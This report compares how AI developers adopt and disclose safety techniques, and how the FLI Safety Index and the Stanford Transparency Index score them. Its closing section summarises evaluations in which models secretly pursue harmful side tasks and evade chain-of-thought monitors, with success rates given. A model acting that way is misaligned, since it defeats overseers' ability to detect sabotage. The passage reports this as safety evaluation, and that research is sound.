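# Uneven adoption of safety techniques across frontier, open-weight and Chinese AI developers

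## Safety techniques, developers and the meaning of adoption

Companies that build large AI models use a handful of techniques to stop those models from helping people do serious harm and to keep them behaving as intended, but adoption is uneven. A few American laboratories publish long accounts of how they train, filter and test each model, while other developers, some with models nearly as capable, publish much less. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that gap comes from differences in safety practice rather than in what developers choose to publish. This matters because safeguards at three companies do little to prevent the misuse of a model that a fourth releases openly.

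### The techniques

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The pretrained model is fluent and knowledgeable but has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow intended behaviour. In the simplest version, people write good answers to awkward prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate them. In learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. In the variant with AI feedback, another model does most of the comparing, using a set of written principles. Some developers also train on a long written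 specification of how the model should behave, so that the model can apply it to requests that no example covers. All of these methods change the model's parameters, so copies of the model keep their effect, though further training can weaken it.

In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes documents on subjects such as weapons or hacking before pretraining begins, in the hope that the model cannot explain what it never learned. The Chinese internet company Tencent removed material that teaches cyberattacks from the training data for its Hy4 model, according to *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese business news site CafeF. However, some of the removed text is also useful to defenders and students, and a model with a search tool can look up the missing information.

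A service-level safeguard runs outside the model, on the provider's servers. Typically a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text, reads each prompt and often the answer too, and the service blocks the exchange if the classifier flags it. Monitors may also look for suspicious patterns across an account. Anthropic's two newest models suggest that safeguards can be separated from the underlying model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of that month's releases, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. These filters also block some legitimate requests, though Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer such blocks than the previous version.

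A guard model does similar labelling, but the developer usually offers it as a separate download. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example, and Meta's developer site has a section for safety tools called "Llama Protections". Anyone who runs a model can choose whether to put a guard model in front of it, and downloading one gives no protection until someone connects it.

In dangerous-capability evaluations, testers try to find out whether a model could materially help with severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. The evaluations do not by themselves restrain the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control (roughly, a model acting in ways its operators cannot stop or correct). Meta tested the model before and after applying protections, and concluded that releasing it in Meta's own assistant left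 an acceptable level of risk. The results with protections describe what users of that assistant would encounter, but the results without them are more relevant for a model that people can download.

A frontier safety framework is the policy that should connect such results to decisions. In it, a developer names levels of dangerous capability and commits to particular safeguards, or to delay, once a model reaches them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, reports that five had published and updated frameworks by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The experts were not very impressed, noting that some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

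### Adoption, disclosure and effectiveness

Saying that a company "has" one of these techniques can mean several things. Adoption is the developer's use of the technique on a model or service it releases, whether or not the developer says so. Disclosure is what the developer publishes about the techniques it uses and the tests it runs. Effectiveness is how well an adopted technique works when someone other than the developer measures it. In practice, these three do not always occur together, though clear examples are harder to find than one might expect.

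xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes close to disclosure without adoption. It publishes a framework with thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, and they judged the thresholds effectively non-binding. xAI could of course have an internal procedure that it has never published, in which case the company has adopted more than its own documents suggest.

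Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, is closer to a case of adoption with little disclosure. It has no published framework, but the same reviewers credited it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents and with measures against threats from models used inside the company. Nobody can cite a case of completely undisclosed adoption, because they would have to have learned of it somehow. This is partly why the Institute surveys companies.

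Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group behind the Qwen models, is the nearest case of effectiveness without disclosure. It did better on benchmarks than the reviewers expected, again without a published framework that would let an outsider work out why. But a good result does not prove that a developer adopted an effective safety technique. A reassuring result can come from a weak model as easily as from a careful developer. In Tencent's own tests, for example, its Hy4 model scored 30.4 out of 100 on designing biology experiments, clearly below the leading models, and Tencent reported no sign that it makes biological harm significantly easier, according to CafeF.

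Outsiders rely mostly on disclosures to judge which safety techniques developers use, so a developer that publishes little may use techniques that outsiders don't know about. If a developer doesn't mention a technique, that is weak evidence that it doesn't use it, but probably still some evidence, because a company that had paid for thorough biological-risk tests and liked the results would have a commercial reason to mention them.

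### Hosted services and downloadable weights

A user of a hosted service sends prompts to the provider's computers and gets answers back, while the model stays on those computers. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Users can then download the model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task), as People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) explains. Many people call such models "open source", but the training data and method usually stay private. Safeguards built into a hosted service do not apply to downloaded weights.

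A developer that releases its model's weights also loses the power to choose its users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes how OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, which it can do because it controls the servers that run the model. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that the financial company Revolut set 2,000 engineers to programming with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Revolut's own servers. Z.ai therefore has no classifier checking those engineers' requests and no account it could suspend.

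Many models are available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. The Chinese start-up Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a hosted service from 23 October 2026 until it released the weights on 4 November. According to CafeF, the download is about 1.56 terabytes and running the model requires a server with roughly eight specialised Nvidia processors. Most users will therefore still reach it through a hosted service, with whatever filters that service adds. A test of "Kimi" might be a test of Moonshot's service, another company's service or the bare weights, and the results may differ.

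### Twelve developers

The table describes twelve developers as of late November 2026. "Open-weight" refers to a developer's main line of language models, not just its newest one, because two of the Chinese companies have recently withheld the weights of a flagship model.

The figures for size are Anthropic's share offering and Nvidia's revenue, from FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026); DeepSeek's fundraising, from OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*; Z.ai's market value, from VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?*; and Alibaba's building plans, from The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. They measure different things, so they support only a rough sorting by size.

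| Developer | Country | Current flagship or main family | Main line open-weight? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Share offering of about $93.5 billion in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | No | One of the three big US laboratories |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | Gemini 4 Carbon | No | Part of Alphabet, among the world's largest companies |
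| Meta | US | Muse Wonder | No longer | Large listed group with a gigawatt-scale data centre |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.7 | No | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Europe's leading AI company, far smaller than the US groups |
| IBM | US | Granite family | Yes | Large listed technology group |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron family | Yes | Revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter |
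| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | Raised about 150 billion yuan in 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Yes, but not Qwen4-Max | Large listed group; aims for 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.4 | Yes, but not yet GLM-5.4 | Listed in Hong Kong; worth about $53 billion in early 2026 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Start-up |

Several of these entries are changing. Meta was an open-weight developer until April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls this a clean break from the open Llama family. Meta introduced Muse Spark's successor on 12 October and offers it to developers through its own interface and coding tool, according to its *Muse Wonder* (2026). Mistral continued to release open weights with Large 4, as PYMNTS's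 *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports. On 10 November, Musk was planning a limited rollout within days of Grok 4.8, the successor to xAI's Grok 4.7, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Alibaba changed course by keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the closed flagship as a departure from earlier ones. According to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, however, Alibaba had sold its top "Max" models only as a service until August 2026, when it announced that it would open one of them, Qwen3.8-Max. By that account, Qwen4-Max is a return to its usual practice after one exception. Qwen as a whole is still the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, and Alibaba has promised smaller versions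 of Qwen4. Z.ai says it will release the weights of GLM-5.4 after "necessary safety hardening" (company announcement, quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*), but it has given no date.

With those qualifications, all four Chinese developers in the table have built their main model lines on open weights, compared with only three of the eight Western developers. Comparing Chinese and Western averages therefore also largely means comparing open-weight and closed developers. If the Chinese group discloses less or does worse on some test, the cause could be Chinese regulation and business habits or the choice to release model weights, and the averages alone cannot separate the two.

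Frontier safety frameworks show how easily this misleads. The five companies with published and updated frameworks in the FLI Index are the same five whose main model lines are listed as closed in the table. The Index covers four others: DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which have published none, and Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute urges to publish a full one. Without Mistral, the gap would appear to be between Chinese companies and the rest, but with Mistral included, open weights fit the pattern better than nationality does. One French company is weak evidence for this. Company size does not seem to explain the pattern either, since Alibaba has far more money than Mistral and no framework.

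Comparisons that hold one of the two factors fixed are more informative. Mistral, IBM and Nvidia can be compared with DeepSeek and Moonshot as open-weight developers under different governments. A single company's closed models can also be compared with its open ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Constellation Research's *Z.ai ups ante in open-source LLMs with GLM-5.1* lists the fourth generation of Gemma among the open launches of early 2026.

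The overlap between Chinese and open-weight developers may also be shrinking. Among the flagships in the table, two of the four Chinese developers currently offer open weights, against three of the eight Western ones, a small difference. Z.ai may still release the weights of GLM-5.4, however. Because Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4 are only weeks old, most existing tests of Chinese models cover the earlier, more open generation.

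## How public scorecards rank developers and treat silence

Two public scorecards each rate many developers on a single scale, and both rely heavily on what the developers choose to publish. For the FLI Index, outside experts grade companies' safety practices. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a team led from Stanford counts how many of 100 pieces of information each company discloses. On either scorecard, a company that publishes little about its safety work can get the same low score as one that does little safety work.

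### How the FLI Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July 2026. Its staff chose nine companies, mostly by their models' rank on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between competing models' answers, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They collected evidence on 37 indicators from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey on matters that firms rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection and the terms on which outsiders test models before release. Because of the cut-off, the grades cannot reflect Muse Wonder, Qwen4-Max or GLM-5.4.

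The indicators belong to six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven reviewers read the evidence and gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can decide that dangerous-capability evaluations matter most in risk assessment while another cares more about outside testing.

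Staff then convert the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0. They average the reviewers' grades within each domain, then average the six domain scores to get the overall score. The ten indicators on information sharing therefore have the same total weight as the four on safety frameworks.

The scores below come from the July edition and from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition of December 2025, which covered eight companies.

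| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Answered the survey in 2025 | Answered the survey in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No | No |
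| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | – | – | No |

The numerical scores are safer to use than the letter grades. OpenAI has a C in the July results table and a C+ in the text beside it. Its score slipped from just above 2.3, the value of a C+, to just below it. The drop of about 0.03 means almost nothing, because if one of five reviewers marks a company down by a full letter in one domain, its overall score falls by the same amount (1/5 × 1/6). The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

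Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead by a wide margin in both editions. The gap between their mean score and that of the other five companies grew from about 1.3 points in December to about 1.5 in July. It widened because the other five companies' mean fell from 1.08 to 0.84, even though Meta improved, while the leaders' mean fell only slightly, from 2.35 to 2.32.

The five may not have gotten worse at safety. Between the editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The Institute also added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. The new indicators are probably not the main cause of the lower grades, because Z.ai and Alibaba rose to a C- in current harms. All three Chinese companies instead dropped from a D or D+ to an F in risk assessment, and Z.ai and DeepSeek went from a D to an F in governance.

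In those two domains the reviewers depend on documents, and they reported finding little or nothing of substance to assess for most of the lower-ranked companies. These companies may have published less about their newer models, or a slightly different panel may have graded the same lack of disclosure more harshly; the published grades are consistent with either explanation.

### How the Transparency Index works

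*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose, not on whether their practices are good. Each company earns one point for each adequate disclosure across 100 yes-or-no questions. Of the questions, 34 concern the resources that went into the company's flagship model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects afterwards. Two team members scored every question separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements, and settled the rest by discussion.

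This leaves much less to individual judgement than the FLI Index does. The drawback is that all questions count equally. A company gets one point for disclosing how much water it used in training, and one point for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results.

The last column of the table below adds up the two groups of questions most directly related to safety, five on risks and five on mitigations. They cover, for example, whether the developer reported risk tests at release, named its outside testers or showed that its mitigations worked.

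| Developer | Model scored | Open weights? | Total out of 100 | Risk and mitigation points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 | 2 |
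| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 | 0 |

Writer and the Israeli company AI21 Labs sell language models to businesses, and Midjourney makes an image generator. The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba also appear on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One passage of the paper gives Meta 28 points, but the published average of 40.69 is consistent only with a score of 31.

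The total score is a poor guide to safety disclosure. Google scored six points more than OpenAI overall but got three of the ten safety points, while OpenAI got seven. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested risks before release and published the results with the model, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their mitigations worked. The scores also describe documents from about a year and a half ago, because companies chose their flagship models as of May 2025.

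Neither index seems to have a newer edition. On 2 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute's homepage still listed the summer edition, and the December 2025 edition is the latest on Stanford's project page.

### Did transparency really decline?

The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the latest result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The title is partly right, but the 17-point drop exaggerates the decline.

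Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the remaining 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. They deliberately made the scoring stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but it must now list the capabilities it trained for after pretraining.

The list of companies changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49. Companies also cooperated less, which affects their scores. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted prepared reports on themselves, sometimes publishing facts for the first time. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did.

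Still, some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its 2025 one. The differences between returning companies are also more informative than the average. All of them faced the same new questions, so harder questions alone can't explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost 2 and IBM and Writer gained.

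### Why open weights don't guarantee openness

The five developers with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points and the eight with closed ones about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 80, account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged about 30. The median was lower for open-weight developers (32) than for closed ones (37), so the scores don't show that companies that release their weights are generally more forthcoming about their models.

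Open-weight developers get some points with almost no extra effort. Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and much of its architecture, so developers have little reason to keep these secret. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned three of the four points for basic information about the model, while Google, OpenAI and Amazon earned none. But releasing weights doesn't reveal where the training data came from or which risks the developer tested for.

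The three well-known open developers scored especially badly on what happens after release. None earned a point for usage data, and DeepSeek and Alibaba earned none for monitoring, which includes reporting incidents and rewarding people who find flaws. A developer can't count prompts on computers it doesn't run, but Wan and colleagues generally gave the point to a company that said it lacked the information and named whoever had it. IBM, for example, disclosed that it lacked usage details from the businesses that deploy its models.

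Customer type seems to explain the high scores better than openness does. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to businesses, which take on a model's risks when they build products with it and may want to know about its data and testing before they buy. Writer scored 72 even though it keeps its weights closed. Amazon also focuses on businesses but scored only 39, so customer type isn't a complete explanation either.

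The comparison also depends on which developers are labeled open or closed. Mistral counts as closed here because the relevant model, Medium 3, was available only as a service, although Mistral's main line is open-weight. Moving Mistral to the open group would shrink the difference between the two groups' averages from about 15 points to about 7.

### What a missing answer means

Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Mistral did not answer, although the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said his organisation had contacted the company many times, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a report from the news agency AFP published by NDTV.

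The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control most of the evidence. For example, it can't assess how much they spend on protecting model weights from theft, since they rarely disclose it. The Institute also can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true, so a company with persuasive documents and weak practice could score too high.

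Not answering the survey lowers a company's score in at least two ways. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and reviewers also use the answers as evidence in other domains. For instance, Google DeepMind and Meta have not published full whistleblowing policies, but reviewers could still consider details the companies gave in the survey or related material they had published.

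Answering the survey probably helps a developer's score, but two editions are too few to estimate by how much. Meta did not answer in 2025 but did in 2026, and its overall score rose by 0.22 while its information-sharing grade went from a D- to a D+. xAI stopped answering, and its overall score fell by 0.52 while its information-sharing grade went from a C to a D. But other things changed at both companies, including a fuller safety framework at Meta and serious incidents involving xAI's products. Scores also fell at companies that did not change whether they answered. DeepSeek's fell by more than xAI's, and Z.ai's fell by 0.24 although it answered both times.

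Reviewers also disagree about what to infer from an absence of evidence. In the governance domain, some thought there was not much to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all received an F. Others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, while several larger companies had documented complaints. The lack of reported cases could mean that employees are free to speak, or that retaliation goes unreported.

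### Turning unknown answers into a range

A single adoption rate hides this uncertainty. Suppose researchers ask nine companies whether they run a classifier on prompts about biological weapons. Five say yes, one says no and three don't reply. The adoption rate is between 5/9 (56%), if none of the silent companies uses a classifier, and 8/9 (89%), if all of them do.

More generally, if *y* companies say yes, *n* say no and *s* are silent, the rate lies between *y*/(*y* + *n* + *s*) and (*y* + *s*)/(*y* + *n* + *s*). The width of this range equals the share of silent companies, in this case a third.

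Getting a single number requires an assumption about the silent companies. Treating silence as a no gives 56%. Leaving those companies out gives 5/6, or 83%, which is right only if they use classifiers at the same rate as the companies that replied. Neither assumption is safe. A company with a good answer has some reason to give it, so the true figure is plausibly below 83%. But a company might also stay silent because its lawyers dislike surveys or because the person who would fill it in is busy. One company that declined to take part in the Transparency Index said its team was too busy.

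The range also makes progress harder to establish. Suppose that a year later six companies say yes, one says no and two are silent, so the new range is 67% to 89%. A journalist might report that adoption had risen from five companies to six, but the sixth company may have had a classifier all along and only now disclosed it. The answers would prove that adoption had risen only if all nine companies said yes in the second year, because otherwise the two ranges would overlap. Researchers can do better by asking companies when they adopted the technique, or by comparing only the companies that answered both times, though the second approach again leaves out the silent ones.

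These calculations assume that every yes is accurate. If one of the five companies has exaggerated, the lower end of the first range falls to 4/9. Outside tests can reduce this kind of error, at least for safeguards that testers can observe without internal access.

### When absence is visible

Researchers can check whether a company has published a safety framework even if it doesn't answer a survey. Five of the nine companies in the FLI Index have published one, and missing answers don't turn that count into a range. They are the same five that answered the survey, except that xAI replaces Z.ai. DeepSeek, for example, can be counted as having no published framework without a reply. If researchers have missed a document, the company can point to it.

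The count is precise only for published frameworks. The number of companies with an internal policy that actually ties dangerous capabilities to release decisions is less certain. The four companies without published frameworks might have such policies, and xAI's thresholds may not bind it in practice. Assuming the other four published frameworks work as written, between four and nine companies have a working policy.

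The Transparency Index also avoids guessing about hidden practice, because it measures disclosure. A company that says nothing about its training data correctly scores zero on that question. But confirming that a company has disclosed nothing takes some effort. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with those of an AI agent. The agent found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and they found information the agent had missed on an average of 8. The agent also picked up irrelevant material that looked relevant, so people still had to check its findings.

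Companies can correct such mistakes. The team sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher on average after the companies responded. The seven that submitted their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for the six that didn't. More transparent companies are presumably more willing to submit reports, so the difference is partly a selection effect. Anthropic is an exception, ranking fourth without submitting a report.

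Some companies are missing from the scorecards. Nvidia declined to take part in the Transparency Index, Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) did not reply, and neither received a score. The published average leaves out the ten companies that the team contacted but did not score. If those ten had scored the same as the six that the team assessed without a submitted report, the average would have been about 34 instead of 41. The FLI Index does not cover IBM, which has the highest transparency score on record, and neither index covers Nvidia or Moonshot.

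The eight companies that appear in both indices rank in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams read many of the same public documents, and a company that publishes little will look bad to both, whatever it does in private.

### Chinese regulation and Western self-governance

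The FLI Index rewards many things that American companies do voluntarily, such as publishing policies and signing commitments. Chinese companies operate under more binding rules on AI services, including security assessments and filings with regulators, and may see less reason to write their own policies. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards for each domain. These summaries distinguish binding national rules from local rules, drafts, general policy guidance and officially voluntary standards that regulators use to judge compliance. The Institute admits that a fair comparison is difficult, since it isn't obvious whether an American company is more likely to keep its own promise than a Chinese company is to follow a draft law.

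Reviewers received this material as context, with no formula for applying it, so nobody can say exactly how it affected the grades. It evidently had some effect, because the Institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. The Institute also criticises all three for leaving the most extreme risks to the government.

The correction makes little difference for severe risks because, according to the Institute's summary, China had no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covered risks from the most capable models and how to assess them. The F grades in risk assessment therefore don't come from overlooking an existing legal duty to assess those risks.

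The objection that the indicators favour Western forms of self-governance is stronger for information sharing. Half of the ten indicators in that domain depend on whether a company has joined a particular voluntary scheme or signed a particular statement. These schemes include the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Institute's own survey, and a reporting process run by the G7, of which China is not a member. A Chinese company could give its regulator a lot of information and get no credit on any of these indicators. Wan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the Transparency Index. Their whole team works in the United States, and they suspect that some of their questions assume American or Western arrangements for oversight. A Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra search to reduce the risk of missing documents.

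The grades give this objection mixed support. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in current harms, where reviewers could use benchmark results and relied less on company documents. That is better than Meta's D- and xAI's F, and much better than their own Fs in risk assessment, which is roughly what one would expect if their grades in the other domains were too low. But DeepSeek got only a D- in current harms. On overall scores, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the three Western companies outside the leading group, Meta, xAI and Mistral, average 0.77. These Western companies did hardly any better even though they had every chance to use Western forms of self-governance, but the indicators could still be missing a Chinese advantage.

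Mistral objected on other grounds, telling AFP after it came last that the Institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, NDTV reports. The objection has some basis, because one indicator covers whether a provider stops users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, and a developer has little power to do that once people have downloaded the weights. But Mistral could publish a safety framework or answer a survey without changing how it releases models. Z.ai's main models are also open-weight, and it returned the survey both times.

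## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

The three companies at the top of the FLI Index publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, which accompany a new model and report its tests and safeguards. Recent examples cover Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (October) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November). Sonnet 5.5 is a faster, cheaper companion to Claude Opus 5.5 and is not Anthropic's flagship.

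Anthropic (2026) summarizes each card on its Transparency Hub and refers readers to the full card for the remaining evaluations. Google publishes a model card and a separate safety and security report. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 14 pages in the card and 217 in the report. That is a big change from 2025, when an AI governance expert called the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro meager. A Google spokesperson said at the time that the company would publish a fuller report once per model family, according to Fortune. The shorter cards are now routine, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists more than 50 of them.

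OpenAI sometimes revises a system card after publication. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a change log, said which alignment tests it had built after training, and warned that finding no failures in those tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

In the table below, "disclosed in detail" means the company publishes specific rules or results on an item, or gives it a substantial section. "Mentioned" means the company acknowledges the item but offers little that an outsider could check. The ratings are minimums because the Anthropic column covers only the company's summaries, and the OpenAI column covers only the main findings of its cards.

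| Item | Anthropic (Claude 5.5 models) | OpenAI (GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Argon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Disclosed in detail | Disclosed in detail | Mentioned |
| Safety training | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Service-level safeguards | Disclosed in detail | Disclosed in detail | Disclosed in detail |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Disclosed in detail | Disclosed in detail | Disclosed in detail |
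| Outside testing | Mentioned | Mentioned | Disclosed in detail |
| Release decision | Disclosed in detail | Disclosed in detail | Disclosed in detail |

No cell reads "not stated". The companies are much more forthcoming about what they tested than about how they trained the model.

### Intended behaviour and safety training

If a developer publishes how it wants a model to behave, outsiders can tell the model's failures from the developer's deliberate choices. Anthropic says it trained Sonnet 5.5 to behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which is public. The Future of Life Institute also credits the company with publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives in Anthropic's own products. OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a document comparable to the constitution, since 2024.

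Google relies more on safety policies that list prohibited content. One of them, according to thezvi, bans medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. Such a list is useful for judging a chatbot's answers but less useful for judging an agent (a model that takes actions such as running code), because an agent can misbehave without producing prohibited text.

All three companies are vague about the training itself. Anthropic reports "substantial post-training" and says that it filtered its data with deduplication and classification, which is too little detail for another developer to copy. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training and 34 on the assessment of misuse risks, according to its contents page. OpenAI offers one concrete detail about GPT-6.2. It found that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks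 (prompts designed to get around safety training) and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this partly fixed the problem.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods private, but outsiders can still measure the results. Anthropic makes this easier by running some tests without the extra safeguards in its products. In one such test, it gave Claude 61 cyber-related requests that break its usage policy, ten times each. Haiku 5.5, its small model, refused 84.3% of the time, and the much more capable Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of the time. With safety training alone, Opus 5.5 failed to refuse nearly one in five of these requests, so the remaining protection has to come from safeguards around the model.

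### Safeguards around the model

Anthropic runs automated filters on Sonnet 5.5 that are meant to detect and block attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

OpenAI's new restrictions for GPT-6 Astra include stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Isolation and encryption mainly guard against theft of the model or unauthorised actions by the model, and do little about users who ask harmful questions.

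Google says that monitors watch Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). For both cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm, Google's safety report has separate sections on how much misuse the safeguards cover and how well they withstand deliberate attacks.

All three companies now also apply different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos already applied to version 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI reserves its strongest cyber capabilities for approved users. Google gives a version of Argon without cyber guardrails to its internal teams and, through its Fairwind Program, to vetted defenders. Vetting is the main safeguard for approved customers, but outsiders know much less about how well companies vet them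 than about how often models refuse requests.

The companies themselves disclose that monitoring works less well when the monitor can't read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job. When an automated monitor could read the reasoning, Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded. When the reasoning was hidden, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 49%. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra does. Thezvi concludes that this kind of monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

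### Dangerous-capability evaluations

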